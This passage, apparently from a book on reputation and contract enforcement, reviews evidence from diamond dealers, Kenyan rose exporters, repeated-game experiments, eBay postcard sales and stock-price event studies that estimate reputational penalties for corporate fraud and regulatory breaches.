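Bernstein's earlier study, *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), described a trade with written rules, that of the New York Diamond Dealers Club. The club then had 2,000 members, who handled about 80 percent of the rough diamonds entering the United States. Dealers made a binding agreement by shaking hands and saying "mazel u'broche", an expression of good luck and blessing.

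The club made it hard for a dealer to replace a lost reputation. An applicant needed two years in the industry, and the club displayed his photograph for ten days so that members could object. New members paid $5,000 and spent two years on probation. A member of one club could trade at any of the world's twenty diamond exchanges. Each exchange had to enforce the others' judgments as far as local law allowed, so a dealer who cheated in New York could not easily start again in Antwerp.

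Members had to take disputes to the club's arbitrators, and the club fined or expelled those who went to court instead. The arbitrators kept a judgment secret if the loser paid promptly, which gave losers good reason to pay. But because of the secrecy, other dealers might never hear about a cheat who always paid when caught.

Diamond dealers used paperwork where reputation was weak. A buyer who made an offer sealed the stone in an envelope, and the offer normally stood until one o'clock the next day. A buyer who regretted the offer could avoid visitors and telephone calls until it expired, and had plenty of plausible excuses for doing so. The club therefore let the seller write an acceptance on the envelope and have a director certify the time.

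These rules protected dealers from each other but did little for people buying engagement rings. A private dealer published a weekly list of diamond prices, generally 15 to 30 percent above what dealers paid. Bernstein suggests the list prices were inflated partly so that jewellers could show customers the list and sell below it, making them think they were getting a bargain.

Dealers also had unusually valuable business to lose. The De Beers cartel controlled 80 to 85 percent of the world's rough diamonds and sold them to only 150 to 200 dealers. The industry regarded a place among these dealers as a near guarantee of success. Bernstein concluded that private rules can displace the law only while members find that following those rules serves their interests.

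Those interests later changed. Richman's *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation* describes how low-wage workers in India displaced better-paid western merchants, while De Beers began to bypass middlemen and sell directly to consumers. By the time Richman published *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (2017), trust among the merchants had eroded and they had lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. This is roughly what the honesty condition predicts when future trade becomes less valuable. But several things changed at once, and the history of one industry cannot show how much of the decline came from lower expected profits.

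### Kenyan roses

Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, found a way to estimate the minimum value of a trading relationship. They studied Kenyan exporters who supplied roses to regular foreign buyers under informal agreements that courts could hardly enforce. The exporters could also sell at the Dutch flower auctions, where prices vary by season. When auction prices were high, an exporter could make more money by breaking its agreement with a regular buyer and selling at auction instead.

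Suppose a buyer expects 10,000 roses at 10 cents each and the auction price reaches 16 cents. An exporter that delivers anyway gives up $600, so keeping the buyer must be worth at least $600 to it. This applies the honesty condition in reverse, using the temptation a firm resisted to infer the value of the relationship. Macchiavello and Morjaria found that this value was higher in older relationships.

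Violence after Kenya's disputed election of December 2007 kept workers away from farms in some regions but not others. Exporters in the affected regions could not fill all their orders, so they had to choose which buyers to supply. They were most reliable towards buyers they had known for a moderate time, and less reliable towards both new buyers and the oldest ones. If they had cared only about the value of future trade, they should have put their oldest relationships first.

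Macchiavello and Morjaria explain this by what buyers still had to learn about the exporter. A new relationship was not yet worth much effort. A long-standing buyer already trusted the exporter, and one missed delivery in a crisis would not change that opinion much. Relationships of intermediate age were valuable, and the buyer was still judging how reliable the exporter was. The pattern fits Cripps and colleagues' account of firms with excellent records.

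### Failed networks and other ties

Networks that collapse early leave fewer records and attract fewer researchers. *Norms & Law* (2012) notes that research on private legal systems consists mainly of case studies of industry groups. If a hundred groups tried to trade on trust and only five lasted, a researcher who studied those five would find that reputation worked every time. Learning how often it works would require starting with a list that included the failures. Richman's work on the diamond trade is valuable partly because it follows a celebrated success into decline.

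People who cheated in these networks risked losing friends and standing as well as business. Maghribi traders shared a religion and were sometimes related, and their fellow merchants often served as judges. The diamond club admitted members' children on easier terms and members' widows automatically. Even Macaulay's executives might belong to the same country club. A firm without such ties might find cheating more attractive.

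The law also played some part in these cases. Diamond dealers avoided the courts, but American courts supported the club by refusing to hear disputes that its members had agreed to arbitrate. The Kenyan exporters probably had fewer personal ties to their foreign buyers and less help from any court, so their deliveries are better evidence that the prospect of losing trade can by itself make a firm keep its promises.

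## Experiments with people in repeated games and markets

In a laboratory, researchers can remove the personal ties that complicate the historical cases. They can pay strangers to deal with each other anonymously through computers and vary only the chance that they will deal again.

### The chance of another round

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) tested cooperation among 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. Students played in pairs, and both chose at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. In one version, each earned 65 points if both cooperated and 35 if both cheated. A student who cheated a cooperator earned 100 and left the other with 10. Dal Bó paid a dollar for every 200 points, so a student whose partner cooperated earned 17.5 cents more by cheating than by cooperating.

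Dal Bó set the chance of another round at zero, one half or three quarters. After each round, a student rolled a four-sided die in front of the room to decide whether the pairs would play again. The chance of another round served as the discount factor, because nobody had to wait long for the money. No two students met in more than one game, and if a student cheated, the next partner did not know about it.

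Students cooperated 9 percent of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27 percent when the chance was one half, and 38 percent when it was three quarters. These figures exclude the first three games under each condition, when students were still learning. In their first single-round game, 26 percent cooperated, but by the tenth only 5 percent did. Much of the early cooperation may therefore have come from confusion, or from goodwill that students lost after being cheated.

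Dal Bó also tested whether behaviour changed as the honesty condition implies it should. When the chance of continuing is one half, a pair can expect one more round on average. In the first version of the game, a student who cheated gained 35 points, but losing the other player's cooperation meant losing only 30 points a round. In a second version, students earned 75 points each if both cooperated and 45 if both cheated. The loss was still 30 points, but the gain from cheating fell to 25. Both students cooperated in 3 percent of rounds in the first version and 19 percent in the second. Changing two of the payoffs by 5 cents made a large difference, as the theory predicts. But even in the second version, most pairs failed to cooperate when both students would have earned more by doing so.

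Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants. They found that people respond much more strongly to the chance of future rounds once they have some practice. For one set of payoffs, they estimated that raising the chance of another round from about 10 to about 90 percent would raise cooperation in the opening round from 49 to 62 percent in people's first game, and from 20 to 81 percent in their fifteenth. Earlier researchers had concluded that repetition made little difference, probably because they let each person play only one repeated game under each condition.

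By the seventh game, 49 percent of players cooperated in the first round when the honesty condition held, compared with 14 percent when it did not. In an earlier paper by the same two economists, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), each person played between 23 and 77 games, and cooperation fell to low levels wherever the condition failed.

The honesty condition leaves out how much a cooperator loses when the other player cheats, though that loss strongly affected whether people cooperated. Two of the experiments in the survey had a seven in eight chance of another round and payoffs that easily met the condition. In one, the loss from being cheated was a third of the gain from a round of mutual cooperation, and 86 percent of players cooperated in the first round. In the other, the loss was three and a half times the gain, and only about a third of players did.

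Dal Bó and Fréchette attribute this to players' uncertainty about whether the other would cooperate. Under their formula, cooperating was worthwhile if a player saw at least a 5 percent chance that the other would cooperate in the first experiment, and at least a 35 percent chance in the second. By the same reasoning, a buyer who could be ruined by one fraud may refuse to deal with a seller who would have been honest.

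Most players seemed to follow one of three rules: always cheat, play tit for tat, or cooperate until the other player cheats and then cheat for the rest of the game. Few cooperated regardless of what the other player did, so a player who cheated could usually expect to lose the other's cooperation.

### A known last round in the laboratory

People might cooperate more in longer games because they have more rounds to play, whether or not they care about the future. To test this, Dal Bó had other students play exactly four rounds, the average length of a game with a three-quarters chance of continuing after each round. In the fourth round, 11 percent of them cooperated, about the same share as in a single-round game. In games that might continue to a fifth round, 35 percent of students cooperated in the fourth.

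In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) had students at New York University play up to 30 games of a known length, each with a randomly drawn partner. In the version most favourable to cooperation, which had eight rounds, players earned 51 points for mutual cooperation and 63 for cheating a cooperator. In the later games, 88 percent cooperated in the first round and 3 percent in the last. In the least favourable version, which had four rounds and in which players earned 87 points for cheating a cooperator, cooperation fell from 20 percent in the first round to 3 percent in the last.

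With practice, players began cheating sooner, as the backward argument predicts, but the change was slow. In the favourable version, when both players cooperated at first, the most common round for one of them to start cheating came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues estimated how each player learned and simulated 1,000 games. In the simulations, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 percent in the favourable version even after long experience, but it soon fell below 10 percent in the other three versions.

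Kreps and colleagues suggested that people cooperate in such games because the other player might be following tit for tat. Embrey and colleagues review several tests of this idea. Andreoni and Miller gave some players an even chance of facing a computer that played tit for tat. These players cooperated more than those who always faced another person. Mao and colleagues paid 94 people to play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. About 40 percent of them were never the first to cheat, even when this cost them a significant amount of money. Players therefore have some reason to think a partner may be a genuine cooperator.

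Doubt about a partner's character may be one reason people cooperate until near the end, but it is probably not the only one. Cox and colleagues showed some players how their partners had behaved in an earlier experiment, which should have removed much of the doubt on which the theory depends, but cooperation increased.

These experiments are good evidence that the prospect of future dealings restrains cheating, but a poor guide to how many firms it would restrain. Dal Bó's students earned $18.94 on average. A student can afford to give up 17.5 cents to act decently, while a manager whose company is close to insolvency may not feel able to give up the gains from cheating. But a manager may have a career to lose, unlike a student in an anonymous game.

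The games also left out several conditions that make reputation a weaker restraint in business. Players saw every act of cheating immediately. Those who cheated bore the whole loss of future cooperation themselves and could not escape it by taking a new name.

### Choosing and recognising partners

Dal Bó mentions an experiment by Duffy and Ochs in which there was a 90 percent chance of another round. Players who kept the same partner cooperated 55 percent of the time, while those who got a random new partner every round cooperated 6 percent of the time. But Camera and Casari, in *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future*, found that anonymous players could sustain cooperation, and that some ways of monitoring and punishing one another increased it substantially.

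In most markets, people choose their partners. *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004) describes an experimental market in which one side offered to pay for work and the other chose how much effort to put in. When nobody enforced the contracts but traders could recognise each other, many formed long relationships, and effort was higher than when they could not identify past partners. Most traders made private offers to a chosen partner instead of public offers to everyone, and they punished low effort by ending the relationship.

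In the relationships that lasted, effort was high and both sides shared the gains generously from the start. This resembles Klein and Leffler's price premium, because a worker paid well above cost loses that extra pay if the relationship ends. The market also had more workers than jobs, so a worker who lost a partner might not find another. The threat to end a relationship would presumably have been weaker if workers had been scarce.

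Brown and colleagues also ran a version in which contracts were enforceable. Long relationships and generous sharing disappeared, and most people traded once and did not care with whom. Reputation seems to have mattered in the version without enforcement mainly because people had no other protection. Brown and colleagues compare that market to a collection of "bilateral trading islands". An honest newcomer may struggle to break into it because most people already have a partner they trust.

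A public record of past conduct can partly replace repeated dealings with the same partner. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, describe a laboratory game in which buyers decided whether to send money and sellers decided whether to ship the goods. Buyers were more trusting and sellers more trustworthy when players could see how the other person had treated earlier partners, but both were higher still when the same two people dealt with each other repeatedly.

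### Selling postcards under two names

Resnick and colleagues then tested the value of such a record in a real market, eBay, where buyers can rate the seller after a sale. At the time, the site showed each seller's favourable ratings minus the unfavourable ones. Most earlier studies had found that sellers with better ratings got higher prices, but the ratings may not have been the reason, because sellers with long records have often also learned to write better descriptions and answer questions quickly.

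The experiment avoided this problem by having one person sell under both old and new names. John Swanson, a postcard dealer and one of the paper's authors, had a score above 2,000 with only one unfavourable rating. He put together 200 matched pairs of vintage postcard lots. For each pair, a random draw decided which lot he sold under his usual name and which under one of seven new identities. He listed the two lots in different weeks so that buyers would not notice the match, and gave the same service under every name.

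Swanson sold 63 percent of the lots under his usual name and 56 percent under the new names. Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers were willing to pay 8.1 percent more to the established seller, after allowing for unsold lots. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 198 usable pairs, and the true difference could plausibly be anything from about zero to 19 percent.

A premium of 8 percent may be too small to deter a large fraud. The average opening bid was about $13, so 8 percent is roughly a dollar a lot. A dealer who sold 50 such lots a week would lose $52 a week by starting again under a new name, but would gain $650 by taking one week's payments and shipping nothing. The fraud would lose money only if buyers went on paying less to the new name for more than about twelve weeks. In the twelve-week experiment, the gap showed no sign of closing as the new identities collected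 up to 17 favourable ratings each, though the sample was too small to show much about this.

Resnick and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on bad ratings. They bought lots from three of the new identities and left one or two complaints against each, saying the goods were not as described. Swanson then sold 35 more matched pairs, one lot in each pair under an identity with complaints and the other under an identity without. To the researchers' surprise, the complaints made no difference to what buyers would pay.

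Buyers had good reason to care about such complaints. In earlier eBay data, new sellers with a clean record received a neutral or negative rating on 0.7 percent of their next sales, compared with 2.5 percent for those who already had one such rating. Perhaps few buyers noticed the complaints, since they had to click on a seller's score to see them. A study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, cited by Resnick and colleagues, found that the percentage of bad ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003. The sample of 35 pairs is also too small to rule out a moderate effect.

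The eBay experiments measured only how buyers behaved. Swanson was honest under every name, so his sales cannot show whether ratings make other sellers more honest.

### Sellers who know what the buyer needs

Economists call a car repair a credence good because the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer may not find out even afterwards. A driver whose car runs well after an expensive repair may never learn whether a cheaper one would have worked, whereas a buyer of postcards can at least look at them when they arrive. The seller of a credence good can cheat by providing too little or more than the buyer needs.

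In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) studied this kind of market in an experiment with 936 participants. They varied whether sellers were liable (required to provide something good enough to solve the buyer's problem), whether buyers could verify what they had received, whether sellers could build a reputation, and whether sellers competed for buyers.

Liability was crucial to how well the market worked. Reputation had little influence, as the theory predicted. Verifiability had at most a minor effect, although in theory it should have been enough to make the market efficient. A driver who doesn't know which repair the car needed gains little from knowing which one the mechanic did.

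A buyer who received more than he needed may have nothing to complain about, so the chance of exposure is close to zero and reputation gives the seller little reason to be honest. A rule that sellers must solve the buyer's problem does not depend on the buyer being able to diagnose it, but it does not by itself stop sellers from providing too much.

Competition pushed prices down and produced as much trade as possible, but it did not make the market more efficient when sellers were free to provide too little. This may be partly because, as Klein and Leffler argued, sellers whose prices are close to cost have little to lose by cheating.

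## Stock-price studies of accounting fraud: measuring lost reputation

Economists usually estimate what a company loses from a damaged reputation by looking at its share price. A share is worth the present value of what investors expect to receive from the company, so if they learn of a fraud and expect lost sales or more expensive borrowing, the price should fall at once. Researchers then don't have to wait years to see how many customers leave. But a fraud also lowers the price for reasons unrelated to reputation, and most of the work is in separating those losses from the reputational ones.

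### How an event study works

An *event study* measures how a share price moves on news, compared with what the market's movement predicts. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, explains the usual procedure. The researcher starts with a period before the news, such as the previous 120 trading days, and estimates how the share normally moves with the market. The standard formula, called the market model, is a straight line:

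expected return = α + β × market return.

The return is the share's percentage gain or loss for the day, β measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move. Suppose α is 0, β is 1.2, and the market falls 1 percent on the day a company admits that its accounts were false. The share should then fall 1.2 percent. If it falls 10 percent, the *abnormal return*, the part that the market's movement does not explain, is −8.8 percent. For a company worth $1 billion, that is a loss of $88 million.

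The researcher must also choose the event window, the days over which to count abnormal returns. Ekkayokkaya et al. (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, advise starting from the day the market first learns the news and keeping the window as short as possible. A longer window includes more unrelated news. MacKinlay notes that researchers often include the following day, because some companies announce news after the market closes.

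One company's share price moves for many reasons, so researchers average over many events. MacKinlay illustrates this with 600 quarterly profit announcements by the 30 large American companies in the Dow Jones index. In 238 of them, profits were more than 2.5 percent below what analysts had forecast. The average abnormal return on the announcement day was −0.68 percent, with a standard error of 0.10, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But the same shares had already fallen by 0.86 percent, relative to the market, in the 20 trading days before. Investors seem to have learned or guessed part of the bad news early, and counting only the announcement day would have missed more than half of the fall.

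Frauds usually come to light in stages, with a first admission, then an investigation, then charges and lawsuits, so researchers add up the abnormal returns from all the announcements. The sum can be misleading because each later fall starts from a lower price. If a share loses 60 percent of its value and then 60 percent of the remainder, the returns add up to −120 percent, but the shareholder has lost 84 percent. Researchers can avoid this by converting each fall into dollars, using the company's market value on the day before, and adding up the dollars.

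### From a fall in price to lost reputation

The *residual method* estimates the reputational penalty by subtracting legal penalties and other direct effects from the fall in a firm's market value. It grew out of work by the University of Chicago economist Sam Peltzman on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising. *Why Wonder Bread Lost No Dough* (Higgins and McChesney, 2003) describes his 1981 study of 23 cases brought between 1960 and 1975. The FTC imposed no fines and could only order firms to stop running the advertisements. Even so, share prices fell by an average of 3.1 percent over the two months around a complaint, according to *No Toothless Tigers at the FTC* (1982), a review in the magazine *Regulation* of an earlier draft of the study. Peltzman called the size and speed of the fall "amazing", and thought investors were acting as if the complaint had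 destroyed the value of the brand's past advertising.

There was no fine to subtract, so the fall had to come from something else. It may have come from lost trust, but if a misleading advertisement was bringing in customers, the firm would also have lost those sales when it had to stop, even if nobody thought any worse of it. Lost trust is an easier explanation to support in one of Peltzman's cases, in which the toothpaste brand Pepsodent won against the FTC but still lost market share.

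In 1985, Gregg Jarrell and Peltzman compared the direct costs of recalling faulty products with the fall in the company's value. The part of the fall that direct costs did not explain could serve as a measure of lost reputation.

A company's share price does not always fall when the authorities accuse it of misconduct. Alan Mathios and Mark Plummer studied 136 FTC advertising cases and mostly found larger losses than Peltzman had, but share prices did not fall for companies that settled on the day the FTC announced the case. Higgins and McChesney examined one such case in detail. In 2002 the FTC objected to television advertisements in which Wonder Bread instantly woke up sluggish neurons in a child's brain. The maker had dropped the advertisements more than a year earlier because they weren't working, and its shares had no significant abnormal return over the two days after the announcement.

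Higgins and McChesney argue that parents had not bought the bread because of the claim, so they had no reason to change their habits when the FTC challenged it. This is plausible, though both had consulted for the company in the case. A single case is also weak evidence, because normal movements in one company's share price can easily hide a loss of 2 or 3 percent.

Accounting fraud requires another subtraction. A company that lies about its accounts has usually pushed its share price above what investors would have paid had they known the truth. When the lie comes out, the price would fall back to that level even if investors trusted the company as much as before. Karpoff and colleagues give the example of a company with no debt and $100 of book assets, which investors value at 1.5 times that figure, or $150. If managers add $10 of imaginary assets, investors will value the company at $165.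 When investors learn the truth, the value drops by $15, and none of that drop is a reputational penalty.

Suppose a copier maker admits to overstating its profits, and the news cuts its market value by $5 billion. If $1.2 billion of the loss reverses the earlier inflation of the share price and legal costs account for another $0.5 billion, the remaining $3.3 billion is the reputational penalty, more than six times the legal costs.

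A copier maker has a good deal of trust to lose, because offices that buy or lease its machines need toner, parts and repairs for years. They therefore have reason to care whether the company is as sound as its accounts suggest. But the $3.3 billion is what remains after subtracting the other two figures, so any error in them changes it by the same amount.

### The cost of 585 frauds

Karpoff and colleagues applied the same calculation to companies that the American authorities had pursued for false accounts. They covered all 585 such actions that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, and the Department of Justice began between 1978 and 2002. A 1977 law let the SEC act against a company for inaccurate books without proving intent to deceive, but 454 of the actions also included fraud charges.

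The legal penalties were small for most companies. Regulators fined only 47 of the 585, and half of those fines were below $0.9 million. Investors' lawsuits led to payments in 231 cases. The average legal penalty across all 585 companies was $23.5 million, but three cases, WorldCom, Cendant and AOL Time Warner, account for more than half of the total. The average is also too high because it counts WorldCom's original fine of almost $2.3 billion, which was later cut to $750 million.

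Investors reacted much more strongly. On the day of the first public sign of trouble, the average company lost 25 percent of its value, and 98.5 percent of the companies with price data had negative abnormal returns. Karpoff and colleagues calculated these returns by subtracting the market's return from the company's, which is the market model with α set to 0 and β set to 1. MacKinlay advises against this shortcut unless it is necessary, but it makes little difference here because the falls were so large. Shares in First Merchants Acceptance, a finance company, fell 51 percent when it disclosed accounting irregularities. It also fired its president, so part of the fall may reflect doubts about who would run the company.

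Share prices fell further after later announcements, by an average of 14 percent when a company revealed an investigation, about 10 percent when regulators first announced proceedings, and 9 percent when investors sued. The largest fall usually came before the authorities had publicly acted. At Beech-Nut, by contrast, customers had ignored a recall and left only after the indictment. Investors in the accounting cases may have been reacting partly to expected legal action, but the penalties that followed were far too small to explain the falls.

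For the 384 companies with both share-price and accounting data, cumulative abnormal returns averaged −38 percent. Karpoff and colleagues divided the total dollar loss into the following parts, and repeated the calculation for the 194 companies that survived until their cases ended.

| Part of the loss | All 384 companies | 194 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators' fines | $5.0 billion | $1.9 billion |
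| Investors' lawsuits | $8.6 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Reversal of the inflated price | $37.4 billion | $21.9 billion |
| Reputational penalty | $101.5 billion | $83.6 billion |
| Total | $152.5 billion | $114.8 billion |

Legal penalties make up about 9 percent of the loss, the reversal of inflated prices about 24 percent, and lost reputation about 67 percent. Karpoff and colleagues describe the reputational penalty as over 7.5 times the legal penalties. Their dollar totals give a ratio of 7.46, and the difference comes from a small error in one of the printed percentages.

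Large companies account for most of these totals. The median company lost only $21.5 million, paid no legal penalty, and had an estimated price inflation of $1.7 million. The calculated reputational penalty was zero or negative for 78 of the 384 companies.

### Estimating the inflation

The figure for inflated prices is the hardest to estimate, because nobody can observe what investors would have paid for a company if its accounts had been honest. Karpoff and colleagues took each company's largest yearly write-off (a reduction in the recorded value of its assets) between the end of the fraud and the end of the case. They multiplied it by the typical ratio of market value to book value in the company's industry. The average write-off was $72 million, and the average inflation came to $97 million.

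This probably overstates the inflation at many companies, since companies also write off assets for honest reasons, such as closing a factory. But Karpoff and colleagues counted figures missing from the database as zero, which could understate it.

The method also assumes that investors keep valuing each dollar of true assets at the same multiple. This may be wrong if the fraud made a stagnant company look like a growing one, because investors pay more for assets that they expect to grow. When the truth came out, they would lower the multiple as well as the asset figure. The calculation would count the extra fall in the share price as lost reputation, even though it only corrects a mistake about growth.

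Karpoff and colleagues found that if the multiples were 50 percent higher, the reputational penalty would still be more than five times the legal penalties. Based on their totals, the inflation would have to be about 3.7 times their estimate to eliminate the reputational penalty. An error that large seems unlikely across hundreds of companies, but a smaller one could change the result substantially.

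They also tried a different method on 47 companies, using corrections to reported profits instead of write-offs. Lost reputation then made up 72 percent of the average loss in share value, compared with 47 percent for the same companies under the main method. Both figures are large, but the gap between them means the estimate of "7.5 times" is less precise than its decimal point suggests.

Other choices lower the estimate. Karpoff and colleagues counted price changes only on the days of announcements, so they missed any fall caused by leaks. Measuring the whole period from the first announcement to the end of the case would have included a lot of unrelated news, since that period averaged more than four years. About half of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, so no prices exist for their later announcements.

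Some of the companies that failed may have been doomed anyway, and the news of fraud merely revealed their weakness. This is a serious concern because companies in trouble have more reason to falsify their accounts. If it explained most of the result, the reputational penalty should be smaller among the survivors. Lost reputation made up 73 percent of the survivors' losses, which makes the objection less convincing, though even they may have been hiding bad news about their prospects. Critics have raised other doubts, including the possibility that journals prefer to publish large effects.

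### The price of an inflated dollar

Karpoff and colleagues also express the result per dollar of inflated company value. For each such dollar, a company lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus another $3.08. Legal penalties accounted for $0.36 of the additional loss and damage to reputation for $2.71, with the one-cent difference due to rounding. For companies that survived, the reputational loss was $3.83.

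At the average rates, the company that inflated its value from $150 to $165 would lose the extra $15, about $5 in legal penalties, and about $41 in reputation. It would end up worth about $104, which is $46 less than if its managers had never lied.

Whether this is enough to deter fraud depends on the chance of exposure, as in the honesty condition. Suppose owners keep the extra dollar if the fraud stays hidden, and lose both it and the further $3.08 if it comes out. Fraud then pays, on average, if the chance of exposure is below about 25 percent. If the legal penalty of $0.36 were the only extra loss, fraud would pay at any chance below about 74 percent. Reputation would therefore deter many frauds that the law alone would not, but not those that are very likely to stay hidden.

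Nobody knows the true chance of exposure. Karpoff and colleagues point out that for every 100 companies that corrected their past accounts, there were about 40 enforcement actions. If misconduct lay behind every correction, the authorities caught about 40 percent of it, and if it lay behind only half, they caught about 80 percent. The researchers call these estimates very rough. Both are probably much too high, because a company whose fraud nobody discovers has no reason to correct its accounts.

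The comparison also treats the company as a single person who weighs gains against losses. But managers decide whether to lie, and shareholders bear most of the loss in market value, though many of the managers were also penalized. A manager who plans to sell shares before the truth comes out may gain from a fraud that costs shareholders heavily.

### Why lying to investors costs so much

Investors who are only protecting themselves can impose a reputational penalty several times the size of the deception, because outsiders rely on a company's accounts to judge nearly everything else about it. A false label on apple juice gave parents a reason to doubt Beech-Nut's other labels, but a bank could learn little from it about whether the company could repay a loan. When a company lies about its profits, a bank has reason to doubt its reported debts, its sales forecasts and the value of its collateral.

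Even a small rise in the return investors demand for this risk can be expensive for a company. Suppose a company is expected to earn $10 million a year forever, and investors require a return of 10 percent. The company is worth $100 million. If investors begin to require 12 percent, its value falls to about $83 million, even if it keeps every customer. It must also pay more for new capital, so it may have to give up projects that would have been profitable at the old rate.

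Customers may also worry that the company will not survive to honour a warranty or supply spare parts. The reactions of different trading partners can reinforce one another, since a company that has to pay its suppliers sooner needs more cash just when borrowing has become harder. Karpoff and colleagues give the energy company Enron, which collapsed soon after its financial problems came to light in October 2001, as an extreme example.

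Karpoff and colleagues' residual also includes some costs that do not depend on anyone else's trust, such as managers' time spent on the investigation, any stricter accounting controls the company has to pay for, and unreported legal fees. They calculate that even if the unreported fees equaled all the fines and settlements together, the reputational penalty would still be about 6.5 times the recorded legal penalties. The cost of distracting managers is harder to estimate.

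If the residual mainly measures lost trust, it should be larger at companies that depend more on trust. Karpoff and colleagues tested this within their sample. The residual tended to be a larger share of the total loss at companies that spent money on research and at those with more than a quarter of their assets in intangible form, such as patents or brands. Such companies rely heavily on promises that are difficult to write into a contract. The pattern fits the theory, but neither link was quite statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

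Companies that had more debt or went bankrupt also lost a larger share to reputation. Karpoff and colleagues suggest that this is because borrowing became more expensive once lenders knew the accounts were false. But the same pattern would appear if the news had revealed that heavily indebted companies were in worse shape than investors had thought. Share prices alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, because investors would mark a company down in either case.

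## Stock-price studies of other misconduct: harm to customers and harm to outsiders

A company that falsifies its accounts deceives investors, who set its share price, but most misconduct harms other people. If reputational penalties arise because trading partners protect themselves, those penalties should be large when a firm cheats its customers or suppliers and small or absent when it harms outsiders, however serious the harm. Studies of fraud, breaches of financial rules, pollution and human rights abuses have mostly supported this prediction.

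### Fraud against trading partners

In an early test in 1993, Karpoff and the economist John Lott measured how far share prices fell after the first press reports that a company might have defrauded private parties, and compared the fall with the penalties that followed. The average company lost $60.8 million in market value. Fines, restitution and other legal costs came to only 5.5 percent of that, or about $3.3 million, according to a University of Washington account of the research. Karpoff and Lott attributed the rest to lost sales and higher costs. Karpoff later used the finding to explain why customers deserted Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

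The 5.5 percent figure for legal costs is based on little data. As Engelen, Enneking and colleagues point out in *Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations?* (2025), Karpoff and Lott knew the legal penalty in only 15 of their 132 cases. Including a few large missing settlements could raise the figure considerably. But legal costs would have to be about nine times as high as estimated to explain even half of the loss.

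Karpoff and Lott found only small and statistically insignificant reputational losses when the victims did not trade with the firm. Armour, Mayer and Polo report in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2015) that Murphy, Shrieves and Tibbs (2009) found the same pattern when they studied how misconduct affects companies' earnings and risk. Armour and colleagues also cite Cindy Alexander's 1999 work on corporate crime, which did not rely on share prices alone. She found that consequences such as staff turnover were reported more often when a crime had harmed customers than when it had harmed outsiders.

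### Forty announcements in London

Armour and colleagues mostly avoided the problem of news coming out in stages by using British cases from 2001 to January 2011. In those years the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated British finance, kept its investigations secret until it had finished them. It sent the firm a warning, considered the reply, and then published a notice giving the facts, the fine and any compensation. It did so even if the firm had agreed to settle. The London Stock Exchange, which enforced the rules of its junior market, followed much the same procedure.

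Investors therefore usually learned of the misconduct and its legal cost on the same day. In an American case, the same information might come out over three or four announcements. Investors in the British cases also had little reason to expect lawsuits afterwards, because British law lacks American-style shareholder class actions. The British regulators later began announcing investigations before completing them, so nobody can extend the sample to more recent years.

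Armour and colleagues began with 341 enforcement announcements. Dropping those about individuals and unlisted companies left 83. They then removed 28 cases in which the news had come out early, 7 in which the regulator had not said how much compensation the firm would pay, 3 in which the firm had changed owners during the investigation, and 5 in which other news about the company appeared at the same time. That left 40 cases, 29 of them involving financial companies.

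The fines averaged only 0.15 percent of a company's market value. In 2009 *The Times* wrote that firms regarded an FSA fine as "no different from paying the quarterly phone bill". But the average abnormal return over the three days around the announcement was −1.68 percent.

In 26 of the cases, the firm had wronged its own customers or investors, for instance by selling people unsuitable mortgage investments or by telling shareholders important news late. In the other 14, it had broken rules that protect people who had no dealings with the firm. Several banks had weak controls against money laundering, and others had failed to report share trades properly. The averages below are percentages of market value, and the last column shows what remains after the residual method subtracts both kinds of payment.

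| Cases | Abnormal return | Fine | Compensation | Reputational effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | −1.68 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −1.41 |
| 26 with harm to customers or investors | −2.62 | 0.13 | 0.18 | −2.31 |
| 14 with harm to outsiders | +0.24 | 0.19 | 0 | +0.43 |

At these rates, a company worth £1 billion that wronged its customers or investors would pay £3.1 million in fines and compensation and lose another £23 million through damage to its reputation. The gains in cases where companies harmed outsiders are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Armour and colleagues suggest that investors in these cases may have been relieved that the regulator had not found something worse.

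Deutsche Bank appears in both groups. In 2004 the FSA fined one of its subsidiaries £190,000 for trading for its own profit ahead of a client's order, which made the client pay more. Two years later the FSA fined the bank £6.4 million over its trading in shares of the truck maker Scania, which had moved the price and hidden the true supply and demand from investors. The second fine was more than thirty times the first, but the first offence gave the bank's clients a much more direct reason to leave.

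Armour and colleagues describe the reputational loss as nearly nine times the fines in both the working paper and the journal version, *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017). That comparison leaves out compensation. On the working paper's averages, the loss is about five times fines and compensation combined. The working paper's conclusion applies the figure of nine to the combined payments, which does not match its own table.

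### How secure the British result is

The two groups of companies differed in size and line of business as well as in whom they harmed. All 14 outsider cases involved large financial groups, whereas the other 26 included the sofa retailer Land of Leather and three small companies on the junior market. A £100,000 fine for failures in reporting trades was unlikely to move the share price of a bank as large as HSBC. Armour and colleagues found that larger companies lost a smaller share of their value, perhaps because investors already knew more about them.

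When the researchers allowed for company size, industry, the size of the payment and whether the case came after the financial crisis began, the gap between the two groups shrank from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5 but remained statistically significant. Nearly half of the original gap may have come from the kinds of companies involved, but who the victims were still seems to matter.

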